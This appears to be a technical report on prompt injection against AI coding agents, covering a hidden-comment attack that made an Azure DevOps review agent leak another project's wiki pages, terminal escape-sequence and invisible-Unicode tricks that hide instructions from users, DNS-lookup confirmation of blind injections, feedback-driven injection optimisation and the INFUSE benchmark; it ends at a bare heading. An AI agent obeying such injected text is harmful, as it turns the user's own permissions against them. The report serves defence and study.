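The attacker needed access to one project in an organization, as a contractor might have. They opened a normal-looking pull request there and put instructions in an HTML comment in its description. The web page didn't display the comment to the reviewer, but the MCP server passed it to the reviewer's agent. When the reviewer asked for a review, the agent accessed a pipeline in another project, retrieved confidential pages from that project's wiki and posted them as a reply to the pull request, where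 the attacker could read them.

The attacker had no access to the second project, but the reviewer did. The agent worked with the reviewer's permissions, so Azure DevOps treated every action as authorized. This is the confused deputy problem that David C describes. Unlike 0DIN's case, the attack depended at every step on the model following the injected instructions. An agent that ignored the comment would have produced an ordinary review. Underhill does not report a success rate.

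Microsoft had already built spotlighting into the server. This defense marks outside text so that the model can better distinguish it from instructions. The tools that returned wiki pages and pipeline data used it, but the one that returned pull request descriptions did not. Extending spotlighting to that tool would be an obvious fix, though the researchers say it makes injection harder without ruling it out. Microsoft acknowledged the report, but Underhill mentions no completed fix.

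### Where one permission made the difference

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a September 2026 flaw that attackers could exploit without persuading the model. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the reviewed version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it, so the owner of the plugin's repository could substitute other code. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that by 21 September Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the flaw, Microsoft had not, and Google did not intend to because it is retiring Gemini CLI.

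The four main cases relied on the model to very different degrees, but in each one, an outsider's text or code reached a process that held someone else's privileges. Each attack also included at least one step that the process didn't need for its job.

| Case | Kind | What the model had to do | Permission whose absence would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Attack | Nothing for the break-in; obey the planted prompt for the wiping | Write access for the build service's token |
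| Cline | Demonstration, then an attack probably by the same route | Run one installation command | Shell access for the triage agent |
| 0DIN | Demonstration | Follow a routine error message | Outgoing connections to unknown servers |
| Azure DevOps | Demonstration | Obey a hidden comment through several steps | Access to other projects during the review |

The Cline theft depended on a second such link, since the publishing job also had to load files from the shared cache. Khan recommended closing both links. In 0DIN's case, blocking connections to unknown servers would have kept the attacker from getting a shell, but a command fetched through DNS could still have deleted local files.

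The Azure DevOps reviewer presumably needed access to both projects, but the agent needed only one to review a pull request. Defra, the UK's environment department, notes in its guidance *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* that administrators can limit which kinds of material the server exposes, such as repositories or wikis. Switching off wikis would have protected the pages in Manifold's demonstration.

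Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two" for pipelines. An agent's workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. Cline's triage agent had all three, as did the build job behind the Amazon Q attack. That job contained no model, but the rule would have been just as useful there.

The rule is easier to follow in a pipeline than on a developer's machine. An agent that only answers issues doesn't need a shell, and its maintainers can turn the shell off once, in a configuration file. An agent asked to get an unfamiliar project running has to read instructions and run code written by strangers, so its access to the developer's keys is the permission to remove.

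## Control characters and hidden text in terminals

Control characters removed the jqwik maintainer's sentence from the screen but left it in the captured test output. Such characters in a model's reply can also interfere with the user's terminal, even when the model has no tools.

### Text and commands in one stream

A program sends a terminal a single stream of characters. Most are text to display, but control characters change how or where the terminal displays it. An escape sequence is a longer command that starts with the escape character and continues with ordinary ones. For example, the escape character followed by `[31m` turns the text after it red. The terminal doesn't display the sequence itself.

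jvns.ca's *Standards for ANSI escape codes* (2025) traces these sequences to ECMA-48, a standard from 1976. The standard defines some general patterns and a number of specific commands, such as moving the cursor or changing the color. The patterns leave room for additions, and many sequences in common use, including those for the mouse, are not in ECMA-48. Terminals therefore differ in what they support. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogs software weaknesses, lists possible effects from changed colors to moved cursors, cleared screens and fake prompts. In some terminals, a sequence can even run an attacker's code.

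Language models have a similar weakness, since instructions and data reach them as one sequence of tokens. The weakness in terminals is much easier to fix because ordinary code can recognize a control character without judging what the surrounding text means.

### Replies that change the terminal

In late 2024, Leon Derczynski, who works on the language model scanner garak, reported that many models can produce escape sequences in their output. Garak now has a test that tries to get a model to print raw sequences, and another that accepts sequences spelled out in visible characters, which do nothing until another program converts them. A third test searches the model's vocabulary for tokens that contain escape sequences. It gives a score of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of such tokens, so one token lowers the score from 1 to 0.5.

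AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, contains results for the first test. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 produced raw sequences in six of 58 attempts, and Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct did so in 12 of 58. The scanner itself asks for the sequences, so the results show what a model can produce rather than how often a stranger's text could make it do so.

Johann Rehberger took up that second question a week after Derczynski's report, in Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* (December 2024). Rehberger wrote a small command-line program that sent a file to a preview version of GPT-4o and printed the reply. The attack had four steps:

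1. An attacker puts instructions in a file or web page.
2. The user asks the program for a summary.
3. The model follows the instructions and includes control characters in its reply.
4. The program prints the reply unchanged, and the terminal carries out the commands in it.

The model could produce control characters, though this sometimes took a few tries. A model with a code-execution tool could produce them more reliably by running a program. Late in the tests, Rehberger found that models can also read them, so an attacker can put the characters in the file and have the model repeat them.

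The effects depended on the terminal:

| Effect | Condition |
|---|---|
| Colored or flashing text, beeps, a moved cursor, a cleared screen | Support varies between terminals |
| A link that contains data from the model's context | Worked in the terminal inside the VS Code editor, but the user has to click and then confirm; Apple's Terminal does not display such links |
| Text placed on the user's clipboard | Pasting it could run a command, but only in terminals that keep the final line break, which most of those tested removed |
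| A domain name lookup that leaks data from the context | Apple's Terminal on macOS; needs no click |

The lookup is the most serious of these for privacy because the user doesn't have to do anything. David Leadbeater had described that weakness in Apple's Terminal a year earlier, in work that didn't involve language models, and Rehberger combined it with Gemini's code-execution tool.

Rehberger's program only sent text to a model and printed the answer. So although removing a model's tools limits the damage in a simulated shell, it isn't enough if the reply goes to a terminal unfiltered. The demonstrations used a purpose-built program and don't show how many real products printed replies this way.

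Any program that prints untrusted text can cause the same problem. Corgea's *GitHub CLI* describes a flaw in GitHub's command-line tool, which printed build logs without removing escape sequences. An outsider who could influence a log, for example through a pull request, could therefore send commands to the reader's terminal. Corgea lists the severity as low. Red Hat's *GitHub CLI* (2026) records a second such flaw, reported in August 2026, that allows command execution. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-47090* describes a similar problem in Claude HUD, a status display for Claude Code, where folder names and branch addresses could contain sequences that forged prompts or wrote to the clipboard.

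### Text that the model reads and the person doesn't see

The second problem is that a model can read text a person can't see, even when both receive the same characters. The terminal acts on the control characters and displays the result, while the model reads everything, including text the terminal has erased.

*Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a test of this on Claude Code version 0.2.76, which did not filter escape sequences from tool descriptions or outputs. The test used an MCP tool whose description instructed the model to call it before answering any question about programming or security. The tool's output described the user's computers in ordinary terms, but one line, in white text on a white background, said that Python downloads had to come from a particular server. When the user later asked a question, the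 model recommended that server. An attacker who controlled the server could have supplied malicious packages.

This disguise works only if the terminal's background is white, and many developers use a dark one. Trail of Bits also describes methods that don't depend on color. Text can move the cursor back and overwrite an earlier instruction, for instance with a fake report that a security scan found nothing. A sequence that clears the screen can hide a much longer passage. Links can display one address and open another, which deceives the person without involving the model.

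Trail of Bits gives no success rates. The disguise only needs to keep the user from noticing the instruction, not make the model more likely to follow it. It is unclear whether control characters also affect the model's response. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) used escape sequences as one way to disguise injected text, but tried each variant only once, too few times to tell.

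Hidden text matters most in an approval dialog, where the user decides whether the agent may act. GitHub's *OpenClaw has ACP CLI approval prompt ANSI escape sequence injection* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the unauthorized Cline release installed. Tool titles could carry escape sequences into approval prompts and permission logs, so whoever wrote a title could falsify what the user saw when approving the tool and what anyone saw when checking the log later. Versions 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24 had the flaw, and version 2026.3.25 fixed it by cleaning the titles at their source. The fix also extended an existing filter to cover a whole class of sequences, which suggests that the old filter had recognized only some of them.

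### Characters without a visible form

Text can be hidden without control characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, contains a range called the tag block, which mainstream terminals, chat programs and code editors don't display. In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) tested whether text written in these characters could pass a user's review and still reach the model.

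Rashidi built a working MCP client and server and tried eight ways of delivering an attacker's text, through tool names, descriptions, parameter definitions, error messages and later changes to a tool. All eight put the text in the model's context. Four got past a filter that searched for suspicious phrases, which flagged none of 25 harmless descriptions. Only one of those four, the text in tag characters, was also hidden from the reviewer in the approval view. The results were the same with three independently written server libraries, which suggests that the cause is the protocol rather than one faulty program.

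The tests recorded which characters arrived but not whether a model followed them. The approval view was also Rashidi's own, so a commercial agent might display or remove the characters. The problem is still general, because MCP doesn't require the text a user approves to match the text the model receives. Rashidi recommends that approval views show exactly what the model will get. *The Invisible Payload* (2026) applies the finding to Codex CLI, where the user sees a tool's name, description and parameter definitions before approving it. If the display left out part of the description, the user couldn't detect the missing text by reading carefully.

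### What command-line agents do now

Agents handle control characters differently, and several fixes date from 2026. Charmbracelet's Crush, a coding agent that runs in the terminal, converts control characters in tool output into visible text and styles them to stand out, so users can see that the output contained something unusual.

AtomCode, another open-source agent, instead strips escape sequences and all control characters except tabs, line breaks and carriage returns, according to the code in docs.rs' *atomcode-tuix 4.23.1*. A variant of the filter keeps a limited class of escape sequences. Keeping carriage returns is risky because on a terminal they move the cursor to the start of the line, where new text can replace the old. Whether that matters in AtomCode depends on how the rest of the program displays the text. The filter's stated coverage also omits the Unicode tag block.

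Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates*, reports that an August release of Claude Code fixed two flaws that could hide part of a command during approval. Tabs or invisible Unicode characters could hide text from the user in the approval dialog, and a specially written command could hide part of itself from the automatic permission checks. On 30 October, Anthropic (2026) changed the list of recently blocked calls so that users can't approve a call they are unable to read in full, even if the terminal window is simply too short to show it.

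These changes apply to the call that a user is about to approve, and none of them is a general filter for tool output. The October change addresses a problem that a character filter would miss, since ordinary text can also be out of view.

Developers can add a filter outside the agent. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) introduced a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers. The program can optionally remove control characters. It also detects changes to tool descriptions and can have a model scan them for injected instructions.

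### What filtering can and can't repair

Rehberger recommends displaying control characters as visible text by default and allowing only those a program needs. In one common notation, the escape character appears as `^[`, which the terminal prints as two harmless symbols instead of starting a command. Removing the character would be just as safe for the terminal, but the user wouldn't see that someone had put it there.

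A list of allowed characters is safer than a list of forbidden ones. Unicode and some older standards include a second range of control characters, known as C1, and BASHing data 2 (2025) found that every terminal tested acted on some of them. Trail of Bits suggested replacing the escape character wherever it occurs, on the grounds that every sequence modern terminals recognize starts with it, but a filter that looks only for that character could miss C1 characters. A filter with a short list of allowed characters would stop them even if nobody had anticipated them.

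It is safer to strip color codes from tool output along with other control sequences, and let the harness add its own colors. Many programs use color to mark errors, which is a reason to make an exception for it, but Trail of Bits' demonstration shows that color alone can hide a line of untrusted text.

The filter has to process text before it reaches the terminal, and it should cover the model's replies as well as tool outputs, descriptions and approval prompts. Filtering only tool output would miss control characters that the model produces itself, as happened in some of Rehberger's tests. A complete filter prevents both the model and strangers from using control characters to move the cursor, start a lookup or send the terminal any other command. The model can still write misleading text.

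The second problem is harder to remove completely. Filtering the display reveals text hidden by control characters, but invisible Unicode characters need a separate rule. Another approach is to bring the model's copy closer to what a person sees. pkg.go.dev's *TERMINAL-TO-LLM* (2026) describes a tool that prepares build logs for models by removing escape sequences and reducing repeatedly overwritten lines to the text that remains. The tool is meant to make logs shorter and clearer, but it should also discard a sentence that later text on the same line has replaced. It would not discard white text on a white background, because removing the color code leaves the words in place.

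Prompt injection remains possible even when the terminal shows a person exactly what the agent reads. If a filter had displayed the jqwik sentence, a developer watching the tests could have noticed it, but the agent would still have read the instruction to delete code. Few people will read everything that an agent's commands print. Someone who does spot an injected line may see it only after the model has received it, when the agent may already have acted.

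Filtering would also make no difference to attacks such as Tenet's false Sentry report, which hid nothing in the first place.

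## What an attacker can see and assume, compared with web chat

Someone who types into a chatbot knows that a model will answer, can read the answer and can try again. People who inject text by other routes usually lack at least one of these advantages, but the model they reach may be able to do much more.

### Four positions

In the table, "author" means whoever wrote the injected text. On a hostile server, this may be a defender.

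| | Web chat | Simulated shell | Hostile server | Poisoned tool output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the text | The user | The visitor typing commands | The server's owner | Anyone whose words a tool will return |
| Does the author know a model is present? | Yes | Not at first | Not for certain | Often not |
| What the author sees afterwards | The full reply | The full reply, in the form of command output | The agent's next requests | Usually nothing |
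| Possible attempts | Many, seconds apart | Many, until one side disconnects | One with each response, while the agent stays | Many, but perhaps none that an agent reads |
| Permissions at stake | Those the chatbot's operator gave it | Almost none | Those of the visiting agent on its own operator's machine | Those of the user the agent works for |
| Who might notice | The chatbot's provider | The defender, who logs every line | The agent, or a person supervising it | The user, or someone who reads the records later |

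A visitor to a simulated shell at first assumes that the machine is real and, like the HYDRA visitor, has to check whether a model is producing the replies before trying to manipulate it. The replies are also harder to interpret than a chatbot's. An error message may mean that the model kept simulating the shell, that a filter blocked the line, or that the machine is real.

A server's owner sees connections and has to guess whether a person, a script or an agent is behind them. The owner can't see an agent's reasoning or its report to its operator, but the agent's next request can show whether it followed the injected text.

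An attacker who poisons a log knows the least about the target. According to *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), attackers who plant text can't control whether or when an agent reads it. They also may not know which model the agent uses, what tools it has or what its user has asked for. But they don't need access to the conversation between user and agent, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, and they often don't need an account that a provider could suspend.

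The positions also differ in who answers the agent's questions. Hofer and colleagues found that GPT-5 often responded to an injection by asking for more details, even when the injected text told it not to. An attacker in web chat can supply those details. When the injection is in a poisoned log, the agent's questions and requests to approve commands go to the innocent user, who may wonder where they came from.

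But users can easily miss an attack that raises no question. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, note that people tend to read only an agent's final reply, because the full record of its tool calls is too long to check. They ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, even though in most of the 41 scenarios an attack counted as a success only if the final reply also gave no sign of it.

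### A network lookup in place of a reply

In a blind injection, the attacker can't see the model's reply and has to infer success from a side effect. The idea comes from web security, where attackers often can't see the output of a command they have injected into a server. So they choose a command that makes the server contact a machine they control, and wait for the contact.

A domain name lookup is a good way for an attacker to detect that an agent has followed an injected instruction. When a computer needs the address of an unfamiliar domain, its request eventually reaches the server responsible for that domain. An attacker who runs that server, or rents a service that does, sees the request. The agent doesn't have to send any text back, and many networks that block other outgoing traffic still allow lookups. If the attacker gives each target a different name to look up, the name also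 shows which target responded.

The cloud security company Wiz reports such attacks in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, published in August 2026. Its honeypots imitated software that companies use to run models and agents, including LangChain and Flowise (used to build agents), OpenWebUI (a chat interface for self-hosted models) and Node-RED (a tool for connecting services). According to Wiz, attackers' requests to these four contained prompts meant to make an agent run a system command. An agent that had a shell and obeyed would look up a name under the attacker's domain.

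Once a lookup had confirmed that the machine ran their commands, the attackers had it fetch further instructions from a public text-sharing site. This kept the harmful instructions out of the application's logs and let the attackers change them at any time. Successful sessions ended with a program that mines cryptocurrency at the victim's expense.

These injections were both direct and blind, so the two categories overlap. The attackers had an advantage over someone who poisons a log, because they chose when to send their text and sent it directly to software likely to use a model.

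Wiz did not capture the prompts. It reconstructed the one it prints from the programs that ran on the honeypots and from published injection techniques, which leaves some doubt about whether a model was involved every time. Attackers use the same kind of lookup to confirm ordinary flaws that let outsiders run commands, and in the same 90 days Wiz saw attackers exploit such a flaw in LiteLLM, which passes requests on to model providers. Wiz knows its own honeypots and may have good grounds for its reading, but the published evidence shows the commands more clearly than their cause. Wiz also doesn't report how many injections there were or what share succeeded, and eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) refers only to "attempts".

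A lookup tells the attacker much less than a reply would. Let r be the chance that an agent reads the text, f the chance that an agent that reads it runs the command, and v the chance that the lookup gets out of the network. The chance that the attacker sees a signal is then

r × f × v

In web chat, r and v are both 1, so the attacker observes f directly and can revise the wording until f rises. The author of a poisoned log sees only the product of r, f and v. If v is 0.8, the attacker gets a signal 4% of the time whether one agent in ten reads the text and half of those obey, or half read it and one in ten of those obeys. Better wording would help far more in the second case, but the attacker can't tell which case applies. If no signal arrives, the model may have refused, the agent may have had no shell, a firewall may have blocked the lookup, or nobody may have asked an agent to look at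 the log yet.

### How much feedback helps

Hofer and colleagues compared two automated ways of writing injections on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from the AgentDojo benchmark. GCG needs access to the model's internals and adjusts individual tokens around the attacker's request. TAP only needs to query the agent. It has another language model write an injection, receive the agent's reply and tool calls along with a score, and revise the text.

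Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP, which sees the model's replies, succeeded in about 45% of trials, and GCG, which sees its internals, succeeded in about 24%. Seeing the replies apparently helped more than seeing the internals, although the methods also produce different kinds of text. In a side test, GCG did about as well when it chose its changes at random, so it was making little use of its access to the internals.

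Against GPT-5, TAP's success rate was below 5% per attempt. The researchers ran each search four times, and with injections designed to work across many tasks, at least one attempt succeeded for 30% of the combinations. A low success rate per attempt therefore gives less protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly.

The same experiments measured how much an attacker loses by not knowing the user's task. On Qwen3-4B, an injection optimized over many tasks did about as well as one tailored to a known task. On GPT-5, the two also did equally well overall, but the general injections never worked in travel booking, which the researchers had left out of the search. An attacker who can guess what kind of work an agent does may not need to know the user's specific request, but the injection could fail if that guess is wrong.

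Injections also succeeded less often when the attacker guessed the wrong model. GCG injections developed on Qwen3-4B kept much of their effect on larger Qwen models, where they succeeded 22% to 36% of the time, but they succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hofer and colleagues did not run this test with TAP, whose readable text might carry over better.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, built a system that tries an injection, records whether the agent obeyed, partly obeyed, detected the text or ignored it, and has a language model revise the text accordingly. The attacker can't see the system prompt or the user's request, but does see the agent's tool calls and their results. On 510 AgentDojo cases, success rates rose from those of the benchmark's fixed injections as follows:

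| Model | Fixed injection | IterInject |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 17.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 47.8% |

Not all of this gain came from feedback, because IterInject also starts from a collection of disguises that worked in Dziemian's competition. On a second benchmark, Chen and colleagues tested the disguises and the revision separately and together against Qwen3.5-27B. For injections aimed at a directly harmful action, the plain request never worked. Revision alone raised the success rate to 18%, a ready-made disguise alone to 24%, and the two together to 67%. Feedback helped more when the attacker already had a good starting point, which anyone can copy from published attacks.

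They also attacked Claude Code, where the full system achieved 5 of 9 goals and a disguise written in one go without feedback achieved 1. Claude Code was running MiniMax-M2.1 instead of an Anthropic model, and the researchers had set it to approve every action automatically, so the result shows what feedback adds but not how well Claude Code normally resists attacks. None of the three attempts to create or change a file fully succeeded.

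These comparisons mix feedback with extra attempts, since a system that revises its text also makes more attempts. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. The researchers trained a model to write injections and gave it at most three per task, with and without information about what had happened so far. Over 1,187 cases against the small model Qwen3.5-9B, it succeeded 38.8% of the time with full feedback and 29.6% with none, about three quarters of the full-feedback rate. The loss could be smaller for an attacker trained without feedback, because this one had learned to rely on it.

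### Practice before the attack

An attacker who gets no feedback from the target may be able to learn from practice cases instead. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SAVOR, a system that learns from its successes and failures on practice cases, then writes one injection for each new case without seeing any result. It beat IterInject, which could query the target five times per case, on both benchmarks and all three models tested. Against GPT-5.4-mini, SAVOR's average success rate was 56.5% on one benchmark and 49.2% on the other, compared with 49.0% and 41.7% for IterInject.

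SAVOR's attacker gets no feedback, but it knows the user's request and the agent's role when it writes the injection. Someone who poisons a log normally doesn't have that information. Each of SAVOR's figures comes from a single run, and the second benchmark had only 60 test cases, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

OpenAI tried the same approach on a working system. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to find injections. The researchers gave the model a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and a simulation to practice on. The model then attacked the real agent by posing as a trusted administrator. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and canceling another customer's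 order.

Many attackers can practice this way, because anyone can subscribe to a commercial coding agent and test injections on it in private. Tenet apparently did something similar before its Cloudflare demonstration. Not seeing the agent's reply matters less to an attacker who knows, or correctly guesses, which agent will read the text.

### Is injection outside chat harder?

A single attempt on a chosen target is probably harder than in web chat. The attacker has to get the text in front of an agent, guess the model and the task, and write something that works without correction. Dziemian and colleagues note that contestants in their competition had an easier task, because they could see the conversation up to the point of injection, knew exactly which tool call to aim for, and could read each reply before trying again. They therefore treat their success rates, 0.5% to 8.5% depending on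 the model, as an upper bound for a single turn and not as an estimate of real attacks.

Many attackers, however, don't need a particular target. A cryptocurrency miner earns money on anyone's server, and a script can send the same text to thousands of servers. If attempts were independent and each succeeded 0.5% of the time, 100 attempts would give a 39% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). An attacker who works this way has little use for a detailed reply, because a lookup is enough to show which machine followed the instructions.

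A successful attack outside chat is also often more valuable to an attacker. A user who manipulates an ordinary chatbot may get a forbidden answer or a hidden prompt, whereas LogJack's agents could run commands in a company's cloud account, and the software that Wiz imitated can hold keys for several model providers. An attacker might reasonably accept a much lower success rate for that kind of access.

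Injection outside chat doesn't always give an attacker greater permissions. The model in the simulated shell, for example, can only write text. The vending machine's agent, by contrast, can spend money and set prices for the business, even though customers reach it through ordinary chat messages. An attacker there can also read the agent's answers, as in web chat.

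## How often injections succeed against agents with a shell

An attack success rate depends on what the tester counts as a success, which harness runs the agent and how many attempts the attacker gets. So the same model can look safe in one test and vulnerable in another, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in LogJack and in Tenet's Cloudflare demonstration.

### Judges and checks of the final state

There are two common ways to decide whether an injection worked. A final-state check is ordinary code that inspects the machine after the agent stops, for example by looking for an outsider's login key. A judge is a second language model that reads the record of the agent's steps and assesses whether the injected text influenced them.

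Suppose the injected text tells an agent to add an outsider's key to a server. The agent complies and looks for the right file, but runs out of turns. A judge would call this agent compromised, but the check would find no new key and report a failed attack. The check can also report a success where the judge would not, if the text asks for a change that the agent would have made anyway for the user's task.

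The check is a better measure of the damage done in that run than of whether the model followed the injected instructions, which the judge captures more closely. Following them matters even when the attack fails, because the same agent might have completed it with a few more turns.

### INFUSE

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on agents that work through a shell. Its benchmark has 40 typical tasks for such agents, including fixing bugs, organizing files, setting up software and writing documentation. Each run takes place in a fresh container, an isolated environment that the researchers can inspect and then delete. The harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, gives the model a single tool, which runs one shell command per turn.

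The researchers wrote 56 attacks with five kinds of aim:

| Aim | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data | 11 | Sending a list of a project's contributors to an outsider |
| Changing data without permission | 13 | Lowering a version number unnoticed |
| Gaining privileges | 12 | Turning a viewer's account into an administrator's |
| Damaging the system or its safeguards | 10 | Switching off the checks that run before a code change |
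| Attacking the supply chain | 10 | Adding an outsider's server as a source of packages |

The injected text was in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. Some was in place before the run, and some appeared only when the agent ran a command. Like someone who poisons a log, the attacker prepared everything in advance and couldn't see the system prompt or change the user's request. The wording was also fixed, so nobody adapted it to a model that resisted.

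Not every task offers a suitable place for every attack, and the number of runs per model varied from 94 to 1,977. Altogether, the 19 models produced 26,220 runs without added defenses. Averaged over the models, the attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs according to the judge and 15.4% according to the check. The judge's rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. This selection includes both extremes:

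| Model | Success, judge | Success, check | User's task done, no attack | User's task done, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 77.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | 18.4% | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.8% | 9.8% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
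| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% | 42.5% |

Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-5 have similar rates from the judge, but the check found far less damage from the Llama model. That fits its poor performance on the user's tasks, since a model that seldom finishes ordinary work will also leave many attacks unfinished. GPT-5 often treated the injected text as part of the job and carried it out. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who looked only at the requested work would usually have found nothing wrong.

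More capable models weren't reliably safer. Across models, attack success rates correlated only weakly (−0.28) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Models that normally took more steps had higher attack success rates (a correlation of about 0.5), but for any one model, longer runs were no more likely to end in compromise. Limiting an agent's steps would therefore not necessarily protect it.

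Injection success varied widely by task. It averaged 51.6% on a documentation task and 49.9% on a file-organizing task, but only 4.6% on an image-processing task. The ten bug-fixing tasks ranged from 7% to 15%. Several of the most vulnerable tasks require the agent to explore files and read whatever it finds, which may make an extra instruction look like part of the work. This explanation is untested, because Nguyen and colleagues picked out these tasks after seeing the results and had no matched group of safer tasks. The success rate was also high, at 49.1%, on a security-related task in which the agent had to remove weak cryptography.

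INFUSE's software records which surface each piece of text came from, but the paper reports no success rates by surface. It therefore doesn't show whether, for example, injections succeed more often in terminal output than in file names.

### Refusals

No model refused in more than 1.0% of runs. In most runs the attack failed without a refusal, because the agent ignored the injected text, never reached it or stopped for another reason.

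A refusal can be a bad result if the agent also abandons the user's task. In an earlier snapshot of the data, the judge labeled 100 of 37,836 runs as refusals, and in 98 of these the agent didn't complete the user's task. Some agents gave up because they believed a false rule or error message in the injected text, which may be what an attacker wants. The better response is to reject the injected instruction and keep working. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in one documentation task, where it described a request to open remote access as social engineering and returned to the documentation.

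### Why Sonnet's 3.2% is not a measure of resistance

Each INFUSE task has a spending limit of $1 to $3 for model use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reached the limit, and the harness then ended the run. An agent that stops early has less time to come across the injected text and act on it, but the run still counts as a failed attack. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the 3.2% to these shortened runs and warn against reading it as robustness.

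The other columns also give reasons for doubt. Sonnet completed fewer of the users' tasks than GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, even without an attack, and the check found signs of success in 11.4% of its attacked runs. Some of these signs may be coincidences, but the judge may also have missed real compromises. Running the same checks on unattacked machines would help to tell these apart.

### How good the judge was

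The judge and the check disagreed on 10.8% of runs, including runs with defenses. In about three quarters of the disagreements, only the judge flagged a compromise. The researchers read 50 of the disputed runs, which were mostly cases of partial compliance. When only the check flagged a compromise, the agent had usually run a command or written a file that it needed anyway.

The judge was GPT-4o mini, which was also one of the models under test. To see how much this mattered, Nguyen and colleagues had models from three companies judge the same 2,996 runs. Any two judges agreed at least 93.5% of the time, and GPT-4o mini was only 2.4 percentage points more lenient toward models from its own family.

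The models judging the runs could agree and still be wrong, so people also labeled 219 runs without seeing the models' answers. They found a compromise in 60 of the runs. GPT-4o mini missed 24 of those 60, while a majority vote of the three models missed 3.

The smaller sample doesn't show that the true average is well above 19.6%. The researchers deliberately included many runs on which the models disagreed, so the judge's errors are overrepresented. On the larger sample of 2,996, GPT-4o mini reported slightly more compromises than the other two judges. The average could therefore be too high or too low, and differences of a few points between models shouldn't carry much weight.

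### The same attacks in Claude Code and Codex

Few people use Mini-SWE-Agent for their daily work, so Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded there and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI with the same model, task and injected text. Of 456 such attacks, 102 (22.4%) worked again.

| Harness | Model | Attacks repeated | Still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 98 | 35.7% |
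| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 28.0% |
| Claude Code | GPT-4o mini | 122 | 18.9% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-4o mini | 118 | 21.2% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 | 50 | 16.0% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5 Nano | 43 | 9.3% |

The 22.4% is a conditional figure. It gives the chance that an attack works in the new harness *if* it has already worked in Mini-SWE-Agent. Write M for an attack that works in Mini-SWE-Agent and C for one that works in Claude Code. The ordinary success rate in Claude Code is then

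P(C) = P(M) × P(C | M) + P(not M) × P(C | not M)

The researchers tested in Claude Code only attacks that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent. With GPT-4o mini, 18.9% of these worked again. In the larger group from which the researchers drew them, 46.5% of attacks had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent. If the repeated attacks were typical of those successes, about 9% of the larger group (0.465 × 0.189) would succeed in both agents. The researchers didn't try the attacks that had failed in Mini-SWE-Agent, so how often those would work in Claude Code is unknown. If one in ten did, they would add about 5 percentage points to the overall success rate in Claude Code.

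The drop from 100% to 22.4% also exaggerates the protection that the new harnesses provide. The researchers selected only attacks that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent, including some that had worked by luck and might have failed there on a second try. The models also completed fewer of the users' tasks in the new harnesses. GPT-4o mini completed 20.5% in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, compared with 62.6% under attack in the main test. The selection of tasks differs, but an agent that struggles with its tools will also struggle with the attacker's task.

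Even so, the experiment is a good reason to name the harness beside every rate, because a model's rank in one harness may not hold in another. In Mini-SWE-Agent, this group of attacks succeeded 11.6% of the time against GPT-5 Nano, 15.0% against GPT-5.4 and 9.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the attacks that succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, 28.0% also worked in Claude Code. All of these figures are for agents without added defenses. In separate tests, stricter prompts lowered the success rate much more than guard models did.

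### The public competition

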